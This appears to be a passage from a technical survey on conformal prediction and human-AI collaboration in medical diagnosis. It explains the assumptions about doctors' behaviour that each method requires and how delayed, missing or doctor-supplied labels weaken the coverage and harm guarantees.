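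The 19 patients who raise the upper limit are the ones the machine could help. To get the limit below 5%, the hospital would have to leave the truth out of the sets for nearly everyone she gets wrong. Even the whole catalogue, which can't harm anybody because it changes nothing, has an upper limit of 24%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the two limits are often far apart. A useful promise about harm therefore requires the assumption that nobody can test, because the one that data can support gives only a weak promise.

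They applied the stronger version to the original ImageNet-16H answers, which people had given without help, and to the data from the 2,751 participants. Every cut-off short of the full catalogue caused some harm. With a 1% limit on harm, the hospital would have to give up the most accurate cut-off. These harm rates come from the formula above, which counts no harm when the set contains the truth, so the experiments would not have recorded cases where a set distracted someone from a right answer that it contained.

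### Asking someone who tells the truth

A household robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several possible next steps and gives each a probability, and threshold calibration on old tasks turns these into a prediction set. The robot carries out the step if the set contains only one, and asks the person to choose if it contains several.

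KnowNo adds the assumption that the person picks the right step whenever the robot offers it. If the robot's sets of options contain the right step for 90% of tasks, the robot then acts correctly at least 90% of the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the worst step of each task, so the 90% applies to the whole task. New tasks must still be exchangeable with the calibration tasks.

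If the person chooses wrongly in up to 4% of tasks, the guarantee drops modestly, from 90% to 86%. Truthful help is a reasonable assumption in a kitchen because the person's own wish determines which bowl is right. That reason doesn't apply to a doctor making a diagnosis. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, people often failed to choose the official answer even when it was in the set. A hospital can measure how often its doctors do the same wherever it has diagnoses confirmed independently of them.

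*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about how the helper behaves, and instead guarantees a limit on missed support, where an AI agent acts alone although help would have materially improved its output. With a 10% target, the agent should ask for help in about 90% of the cases where help would make a difference.

The agent learns whether help was useful only if it asks for help. It therefore asks whenever a score for the value of help exceeds a moving cut-off, and sometimes asks at random when the score is lower. If it asks in 5% of the low-scoring cases, each useful answer from those cases counts as 20, to account for the cases in which it didn't ask.

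The guarantee doesn't protect the agent from bad advice. Suppose a tired clinician talks a medical assistant out of a correct diagnosis. The help wasn't beneficial, so it can't count as missed support, and the agent's wrong final answer doesn't affect the error rate. Kiyani and colleagues also suggest counting any changed answer as an improvement if the helper is reliable, but this shortcut reintroduces the assumption that help is truthful.

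### Estimates that hold up in conversation

We can't expect truthful help from a doctor who is herself unsure. Classical agreement theory lets both parties be unsure but requires them to be perfect Bayesians with the same starting beliefs. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this requirement with a condition called conversation calibration.

Suppose the doctor and the model take turns estimating the probability that a patient is ill. Across all conversations in which the model estimated 30% and the doctor then replied 60%, the condition requires that about 60% of the patients are ill. The same must hold for every other pair of consecutive estimates, including the model's replies to the doctor. The protocol can correct the model's estimates to satisfy the condition, but the hospital has to assume that the doctor's estimates satisfy it.

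Let m be the model's estimate, h her reply, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. A short calculation shows why her reply improves the estimate.

1. Algebra gives (m − Y)² − (h − Y)² = (m − h)² + 2(m − h)(h − Y).
2. Average over all conversations with the same m and h. By conversation calibration, h − Y averages zero, so the last term vanishes.
3. The average squared error therefore falls by (m − h)². The larger the disagreement, the larger the improvement.

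Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so these improvements can't add up to more than 1. While the two estimates differ by at least 10 percentage points in at least 5% of conversations, each turn reduces the average squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so such disagreement can last at most 2,000 turns. If the first estimate already has an average squared error of 0.1, the limit is 200 turns, which is still more than a doctor would accept.

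In another version of the protocol, the doctor names only the action she prefers, such as a treatment, instead of stating probabilities. This partly answers Noorani and colleagues' objection that agreement methods require reports that doctors don't normally give.

Conversation calibration is stronger than the ordinary calibration in Peng and colleagues' counterexample, where averaging two calibrated opinions reduced accuracy. In their table, all three patients to whom the doctor gave 60% and the model 30% were ill, so she violates conversation calibration if she hears the 30% and repeats her 60%. Her reply can also be less accurate than the model's estimate. If only 40% of the patients in such conversations were ill, the model's 30% would be closer than her 60%.

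A hospital can test the condition on past conversations, but it needs many of them. If it sorts each party's estimates into ten bins, there are 100 possible pairs at each turn. With 10,000 conversations, each pair has 100 cases on average, and the observed frequency for a pair with 100 cases would have a standard deviation of up to about five percentage points from chance alone.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the two parties have used all their combined information. Suppose patients have a disease when exactly one of two signs is present, and each sign occurs independently in half of all patients. The doctor observes one sign and the model receives the other as input. Both estimate a 50% chance of disease for every patient, so they agree at once and are perfectly calibrated, although the two signs together would be enough to diagnose every patient correctly.

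*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Globus-Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that two parties can achieve accuracy comparable to that of rules using both parties' information, under two conditions. First, each party must do well against a class of rules based on its own information. Second, whenever a joint rule would improve on a constant estimate, some rule based on one party's information must improve on it too. The disease with two signs violates the second condition.

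### People who change in a known way

None of these conditions describes how a doctor changes over time. Barber and colleagues showed that a limit on the amount of drift can preserve some coverage for the next patient. But a hospital may also know something about how its doctors change, for instance that they tire during a shift.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) study systems that either answer a case themselves or pass it to an expert. They assume that the relation between a case's inputs and its true answer stays fixed, while the expert's chance of being right may change over time. If the model's and the expert's chances of being right are both known, the best rule is to pass the case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, the hospital would consult a doctor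 in the morning, when she is right 85% of the time, but not in the evening, when she is right 75% of the time.

Such changes can be large. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

Their system learns the pattern of drift from training data and uses the expert's recent record. They tested it on simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for one that ignored time. When the researchers replayed this annotator's real answers, the gain was 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.0.

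Most of the gain came from knowing the curve in advance. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the system still reached 93.3%. When the simulated expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points temporarily, feedback added only about 0.6 points. The method may therefore help little when a doctor moves to a new shift pattern or tires only on difficult cases. The optimal rule also has no finite-sample guarantee, because the system has to estimate the doctor's current accuracy and may do so badly. If it rarely consults her, its estimate may stay too low after she has recovered.

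The doctor in this model gets tired, but not because of the machine. Li and colleagues' staged method for lowering a cut-off allows her to react to the machine, as long as a small change in the cut-off causes only a small change in the error rate. This condition fails if she stops checking the sets as soon as they seem short enough to trust. The hospital can measure how she reacted to cut-offs it has already used, but not how she will react to the next one.

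*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people react to the way advice is presented. A doctor may respond differently to a bare diagnosis, a confidence figure or a warning. The method chooses whether to consult her, what to show her, and how to combine her answer with the model's. It assumes no formula for her reaction, but it does assume that, for similar cases, a display has the same distribution of effects in future use as in the old data. The old data must also include every option with at least a minimum probability γ for every kind of case.

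From these data, the method learns to predict the losses that each option would cause. The predictions needn't be right for each patient. They need only match the true average loss, within ε, for the chosen policy and for each policy in a comparison class. The method then favours options with low predicted losses, and a setting τ controls how strongly. With |A| options, the chosen policy's expected loss satisfies

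expected loss ≤ best expected loss in the comparison class + 2ε + (ln |A|)/τ.

One ε covers the error in predicting the chosen policy's loss, and the other covers the same error for its best competitor. The last term accounts for sometimes choosing an option that doesn't have the lowest predicted loss. With 20 options, ε = 0.01 and τ = 100, the total gap is about 0.05. The bound holds for a range of losses and consultation costs, so a hospital can change its priorities without retraining the system.

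Rarely shown displays require much more data. If the hospital has shown a warning to 1% of some group of patients instead of 10%, the sample size that suffices under Gao and colleagues' theorem grows by a factor of 100. They also prove that, in the worst case, the sample size required by any method grows at least tenfold.

One experiment used a simulator fitted to real people's responses to advice on whether a text was sarcastic. Consulting the simulated person every time, with the advice unaltered, gave 72.2% accuracy. A learned policy reached 80.6% while consulting the person again in only 9.9% of cases, so much of the improvement seems to come from asking less often. The simulator responds the same way throughout, as the theorem requires, but a real doctor might take the first red warning seriously and ignore the fiftieth. A hospital could detect this by comparing her early and late responses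 to the same warning.

### Regret when advice changes the doctor

A doctor who grows used to warnings causes a further problem, because she can make a poor system look like the best one available. Suppose her error rate depends on whether she sees the machine's set today and whether she saw one for her previous patient:

| | Set shown today | No set today |
|---|---|---|
| Set shown for the previous patient | 10% | 20% |
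| No set for the previous patient | 4% | 8% |

She does better with a set in both rows, but having had one for the previous patient makes her less careful. If the hospital always shows the set, she makes about 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If it never showed one, she would make only 80. Ordinary regret instead compares always showing the set with hiding it on each occasion while leaving her past unchanged, which would give 200 errors, so showing the set looks clearly right by that measure.

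A trial that randomizes whether the set is shown for each patient can mislead in the same way. In this example, the error rate would be 7% with the set and 14% without it, but neither figure is the error rate of a hospital that always shows sets or of one that never does.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose policy regret instead in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Policy regret compares the learner's losses with those it would have had by using the alternative from the start, including the effect of the different reactions this would have caused. In the example, policy regret is 20 errors per 1,000 patients.

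No learner can guarantee low policy regret if a person's reactions may depend on the entire past. For example, a doctor might decide after her first patient whether to trust the machine and never reconsider. If the hospital started with the wrong display, it can't undo her decision, whatever it learns later.

The stronger promise is possible if her reactions depend only on the last few patients. The hospital can then keep each display for a block of patients much longer than her memory, so that her earlier experience affects only the start of each block. If ordinary regret grows like √T over T patients, policy regret under this method grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the average policy regret per patient is five percentage points after 8,000 patients and one point after a million.

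Trials can test for a short memory by comparing a person's responses to the same display after different histories, but they can't rule out effects that take years to appear, such as the gradual loss of a diagnostic skill. The theorem for Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's bandit method assumes that people's answers don't depend on earlier sets, which makes ordinary regret and policy regret the same.

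### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption about the person | Promise it buys | Can data test it? | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices follow a formula with fixed ratios | A cut-off that is close to the best for her accuracy | Yes, by varying the sets | A doctor who treats similar diseases as one group |
| Shorter sets with the truth are at least as good on average | Upper and lower limits on decision-level counterfactual harm, often far apart | Yes, for groups of similar cases | Doctors who do better on average with more reminders |
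| The same holds for each doctor and patient | The harm rate itself, and a faster search for the best cut-off | No | A doctor who needs a reminder for one patient |
| She picks the right option whenever it is offered | Correct action at the coverage rate | Yes, if the truth comes from elsewhere | A doctor who is herself unsure |
| Her replies are calibrated given the model's last estimate | Agreement in a limited number of turns, with no loss of accuracy in squared error | Yes, with thousands of conversations | A doctor who repeats her first estimate |
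| Small changes in the cut-off change the error rate only slightly | A limit on errors while the hospital lowers the cut-off | Only for cut-offs already tried | A doctor who suddenly stops checking |
| Her accuracy follows a pattern that the system has learned | The best rule for when to consult her, without a finite-sample guarantee | Yes, in later sessions | A doctor on a new shift pattern |
| She always responds to a display in the same way | A nearly optimal choice of display and consultation | Yes, by comparing early and late responses | A doctor who grows tired of warnings |
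| She reacts only to the last few patients | Low policy regret | Partly | A doctor who never revises her first impression |

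## What if the right answer is late, missing or supplied by the person?

Updating a moving cut-off after every patient requires knowing whether the machine's set contained the true diagnosis. But a biopsy may take a week, and a patient who goes home may never come back. The recorded diagnosis may even come from the doctor, when the guarantee is supposed to hold without a model of the doctor's behaviour.

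Suppose the hospital uses a single cut-off for all diagnoses, with a 10% target for misses and a step size of 0.05. A miss raises the cut-off by 0.045, and a hit lowers it by 0.005. If the hospital learns each diagnosis immediately, the telescoping proof shows that the number of misses stays within 21 of 10% of the cases.

### Waiting for the biopsy

Now suppose that every result arrives, but up to d patients late, and the hospital moves the cut-off when each one arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026) extend the proof to this case in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. The proof follows, with α for the target and η for the step size.

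1. Each patient still causes one update, only later. Once the last results are in, the excess number of misses over T patients is again the distance the cut-off has moved, divided by η.
2. While the cut-off is above 1, every new set contains the whole catalogue and can't miss. Any further rise must come from patients who received their sets before the cut-off passed 1 and whose results were still outstanding. There are at most d + 1 of them.
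3. Each of them raises the cut-off by at most η(1 − α), so it never exceeds 1 + η(1 − α)(d + 1). By the same argument, it never falls below −ηα(d + 1).
4. If the cut-off starts between 0 and 1, it therefore moves by at most 1 + η(d + 1), which gives

|error rate − α| ≤ 1/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T.

A delay of d patients adds d/T to the margin. If a clinic sees ten patients a day and waits five days for results, d is 50, and the margin grows from 21/T to 71/T. After 1,000 patients, that is 7.1 percentage points instead of 2.1. This holds whatever the doctor does, even if she influences how long each result takes, provided that none takes longer than d patients. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) contains a similar bound, in which the delay multiplies only the part of the margin that comes from the step size.

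The bound doesn't show how sharply the size of the sets can swing. Suppose the doctor stops entering symptoms in the record, so that true diagnoses now score 0.95 while the cut-off stands at 0.80. The machine's sets leave out the true diagnosis for more than 50 patients before enough results come back to correct the cut-off. The remaining results then push the cut-off above 3, and more than 400 patients get a set containing every diagnosis before the cut-off falls below 1 again.

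*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses an update that avoids this pile-up. In the hospital, it would amount to using 51 cut-offs in rotation, so that each one's last result is back before it is used again. But each cut-off has its own margin of 21 misses, so the total margin is 1,071 misses instead of 71.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same rotation to ensure that misses never exceed 10% of the patients so far. Each of the 51 copies then cannot miss until its tenth patient, so the first 459 patients all get the whole catalogue.

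In practice, a delay matters more when things change quickly. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A delay of 50 patients does little damage if a doctor's habits drift over thousands of patients, but a correction based on last week's habits is useless if her habits change daily. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors resembled the ones just before them, and less well when the data switched between regimes.

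### Answers that arrive by chance

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that learn a task from a person's demonstrations and then receive occasional corrections. Around its planned movement, the robot puts an interval that should contain the movement the person would have made. The person demonstrates that movement only some of the time, so some of the right answers never arrive.

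The intermittent quantile tracking algorithm moves the cut-off only when the right answer arrives, and divides the step by the probability of receiving one. If the hospital confirms one diagnosis in five at random, this makes the step for each confirmed case five times as large.

The weights matter because hospitals follow up some patients more often than others. Suppose half the patients are easy and half are hard, and the hospital confirms the diagnosis for 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the machine misses 5% of the easy and 35% of the hard patients, its error rate among confirmed cases is

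(0.5 × 5% + 0.1 × 35%)/0.6 = 10%.

In the files, the machine's error rate appears to be exactly on target, but it is actually 20%. Counting each confirmed easy case twice and each confirmed hard case ten times removes the discrepancy.

With a constant p, the expected error rate is within 1/(ηT) + 1/(pT) of the target. For p = 0.2 and η = 0.05 this is 25/T, only slightly more than with complete answers, but a single confirmed miss raises the cut-off by 0.225. If the hospital keeps that rise at 0.045, the margin becomes 21 divided by the expected number of confirmed cases, or 10.5 percentage points after 1,000 patients. Zhao and colleagues found that, on Amazon's share price with one label in ten, dividing by p produced much wider intervals when the steps were already large.

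They state their bound for every run, but their proof averages over which answers arrive. If by chance no answers arrived, the cut-off would never move, and the machine could miss every patient. Wang and Simeone state the bound for the expected error rate, which is what the proof supports. In the example with one confirmed case in five, chance alone gives the error rate over 1,000 patients a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

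The doctor can still behave in any way, including reacting to everything that has happened so far. But the hospital now has to know how likely each answer is to arrive, and among patients with the same p, arrival must not depend on whether the machine missed. A doctor who mainly reports the machine's mistakes violates this condition.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, a robot carried a cup to the place an expert preferred, and after five episodes the expert switched to preferring another. The simulated expert volunteered corrections 20% of the time. One method, ConformalDAgger, also asks for help when its intervals become wide. Right after the change, the expert's interventions rose from about 20% of the time to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. They stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several versions of the robot's policy disagree. ConformalDAgger's miss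 rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, compared with 100% and 40% for EnsembleDAgger. When the expert's preference didn't change, the two methods performed similarly.

A real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard also requested more help after its human teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags. The researchers knew p because their interface prompted the teacher at random 20% of the time. A hospital that waits for busy doctors to volunteer corrections does not know p.

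It can create one by drawing patients for follow-up itself. Wang and Simeone study a team that can track only a few pending cases at once. The team chooses these cases at random and weights the results. In a test with photographs and delays of up to 100 cases, tracking four at a time worked about as well as tracking all of them. A simpler rule that used only the quickest results stayed above its target because those results came in bursts.

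### When a miss hides the true diagnosis

Suppose the laboratory tests only for the diseases in the machine's set. A positive test reveals the true diagnosis. If every test is negative, the hospital knows that the set left out the true diagnosis, but not what the patient has. This is called semi-bandit feedback.

A single moving cut-off can be updated from the hit or miss alone, so its coverage guarantee still holds for any doctor. With the two cut-offs of Noorani and colleagues, the hospital must also know after a miss whether the true diagnosis was on the doctor's list, because that determines which cut-off to raise. It can find out by also testing for everything on her list.

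Calibrating on the confirmed diagnoses alone lowers coverage with each recalibration. Suppose the scores of true diagnoses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cut-off starts at 0.90, which gives 90% coverage. The confirmed diagnoses all score below 0.90. If the hospital recalibrates on them after a month, their 90th percentile, 0.81, becomes the new cut-off. The next month's confirmed diagnoses all score below 0.81, so the cut-off falls to 0.73, and so on. Each new cut-off covers 90% of the confirmed diagnoses used to set it, but by the seventh month the sets contain the true diagnosis for only 48% of patients.

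*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) breaks this loop with a cut-off that starts high enough to exclude nothing and can only fall. When a set misses the right answer, the method uses the current cut-off in place of the unseen score. This works as long as the cut-off is above its ideal value, because the unseen score is then above the ideal too, and how far above doesn't matter. A safety margin for sampling error makes it very likely that the cut-off never falls below the ideal. With a 10% target and 10,000 patients, roughly the first 920 get the whole catalogue.

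Ge and colleagues assume that cases are independent draws from one distribution. Their method therefore doesn't need a model of the doctor, provided her behaviour stays the same. If her habits changed and true diagnoses began to score higher, a cut-off that can only fall could not adjust.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, allow each case to depend on the machine's earlier sets, as it would if a doctor reacted to them. Their method learns by trial and error which of several cut-offs has the lowest total loss. With a 10% target, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a hit, not counting a set-size term that shrinks over time.

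They link regret to coverage with a lemma that bounds the gap between the miss rate and the target by the regret per case plus a remainder. But their definition of the remainder includes that same gap, so the lemma proves nothing about it. A direct calculation does bound the miss rate. Always returning the catalogue would give a loss of 0.19 per patient, and the loss from a miss is 0.72 higher. If we ignore the size term, the miss rate is therefore at most the regret per patient divided by 0.72.

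This bound holds for a doctor who reacts to the machine. But if the regret per patient shrinks to zero, the miss rate must also shrink to zero instead of settling at 10%, which generally requires longer sets. Yang and colleagues report sets of reasonable size in their experiments, so this problem may take a long time to appear.

### When the doctor's decision hides the outcome

Reweighting can't help if some patients have no chance of being checked. If a scan is the only way to confirm a diagnosis and the doctor sends 600 of 1,000 patients home without one, those 600 have no confirmed diagnosis. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

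| | Patients | Machine's misses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Sent home | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |

The hospital sees only the top row, which is exactly on target. It can conclude only that the machine missed between 40 and 640 of the 1,000 patients, or 4% to 64%.

The online guarantee still holds for the scanned patients, even if the doctor deliberately scans only those on whom the machine does well. It doesn't cover patients she sends home without a scan. The machine may also affect who gets a scan. If a patient has a pulmonary embolism but the machine's set omits it, and the doctor therefore doesn't order a scan, the error never enters the files.

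The hospital could scan a random 10% of the patients she would otherwise send home, which would be 60 people. If the machine missed 15 of them, the estimated error rate for all patients would be 19%, with a 95% margin of about seven percentage points. The hospital could also use these patients to adjust the cut-off, counting each one as ten patients.

Sometimes a random check is impossible because the outcome doesn't exist. A court that jails a defendant can't find out whether he would have returned for his trial. To learn this, it would have to release some defendants at random, and few judges would agree to that.

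### What does an expert's answer cost?

An expert may be able to give the right answer, but her time may be too expensive to ask her about every case. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider a machine that either issues a set of possible answers or hands the case to an expert. The machine receives the right answer only for cases it hands over, so it gets no feedback on whether the sets it issued contained the right answer.

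The method asks the expert about a randomly chosen fraction, 1/T^(1/3), of the T cases and uses the answers to estimate how every cut-off would have performed. The coverage guarantee comes from a reward scheme. A set that contains the truth receives a reward between β, the coverage the hospital wants, and 1, with higher rewards for stricter cut-offs. The reward is zero if the set misses the truth or the expert is asked.

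1. No case earns more than 1, so the number of hits is at least the total reward.
2. Always returning the catalogue would earn βT, so the total reward is at least βT minus the regret.
3. With M candidate cut-offs, the expected regret is at most T^(2/3) × (1 + 2√(ln M)).
4. Dividing by T gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (1 + 2√(ln M))/T^(1/3).

With 20 cut-offs and 8,000 patients, the machine queries the expert about 400 of them, and expected coverage may fall short of β by up to 22 percentage points. With a million patients, it queries the expert about 10,000, and the shortfall may be up to 4.5 points. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a cleverer rule for when to query the expert can't improve these rates in the worst case.

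The hospital gets a better coverage bound if the expert can check cases after the machine has produced its prediction sets. With intermittent quantile tracking and 400 random checks among 8,000 patients, the expected error rate is within about 5 percentage points of its target. But that method has no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues use a regret bound to discourage needlessly loose cut-offs.

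They also assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. It can be the worst possible sequence for the machine, but it can't depend on what the machine does, so their guarantee doesn't cover a doctor who changes her lists after seeing the machine's sets. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) restricts the cases further. Its assumptions include independent, identically distributed cases and a geometric condition involving convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides and no dents.

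### When the doctor writes the answer key

If the doctor's own entries serve as the truth, the guarantee is about agreement with her, even though the patient's disease doesn't change when she changes her mind. For Zhao and colleagues' whiteboard robot, agreement with the teacher was the goal, so when the teacher switched to zigzags, the right movement changed and the robot was supposed to follow.

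Honest mistakes in the labels can make the recorded error rate differ from the true one by at most the share of wrong labels. If the recorded rate is 10% and 3% of the labels are wrong, the true rate is between 7% and 13%. The hospital needs an outside estimate of that 3%, because the files don't contain it.

Disagreement among doctors makes the target ambiguous. Suppose all doctors agree on 80 of 100 patients. For the other 20, half the doctors would diagnose asthma in all 20 and half would diagnose bronchitis. The machine's sets contain the agreed diagnosis for the 80, and only asthma for the 20. If a randomly chosen doctor labels each patient, the expected error rate is 10%. If one doctor labels every patient, the error rate is 0% or 20%, depending on which doctor the hospital picks.

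A doctor who sees the machine's sets before writing the labels can also manipulate the cut-off. If she wants the machine to list every diagnosis, she can record a false diagnosis outside the set five times in a row, which raises the cut-off from 0.80 to above 1. About one false label in every ten patients is then enough to keep it there. The recorded error rate settles near 10%, although the machine's sets almost always contain the true diagnosis.

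If she prefers short lists, she can hide misses by recording the machine's top suggestion as the truth. Suppose she does this for two misses out of three. The cut-off then tends to settle where the machine misses 30% of diagnoses, because only 10% are recorded as misses. The telescoping proof holds in both cases, but only for the recorded error rate. That rate would approach 10% whatever she recorded, so it can't reveal the manipulation.

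The limits on harm and missed recoveries are even less useful if she writes both the list and the label. Suppose she always records the first diagnosis on her list as the true one. In the files she is then never wrong, so the machine has nothing to recover, and the limit on counterfactual harm guarantees only that the machine will rarely drop her first choice.

The hospital can instead draw patients at random and have a second doctor label them without seeing the machine's set or the first doctor's list. It then adjusts the cut-offs using only the second doctor's labels, weighted to account for each patient's chance of being drawn. The guarantee again holds whatever the first doctor does, but it now concerns agreement with the second doctor.
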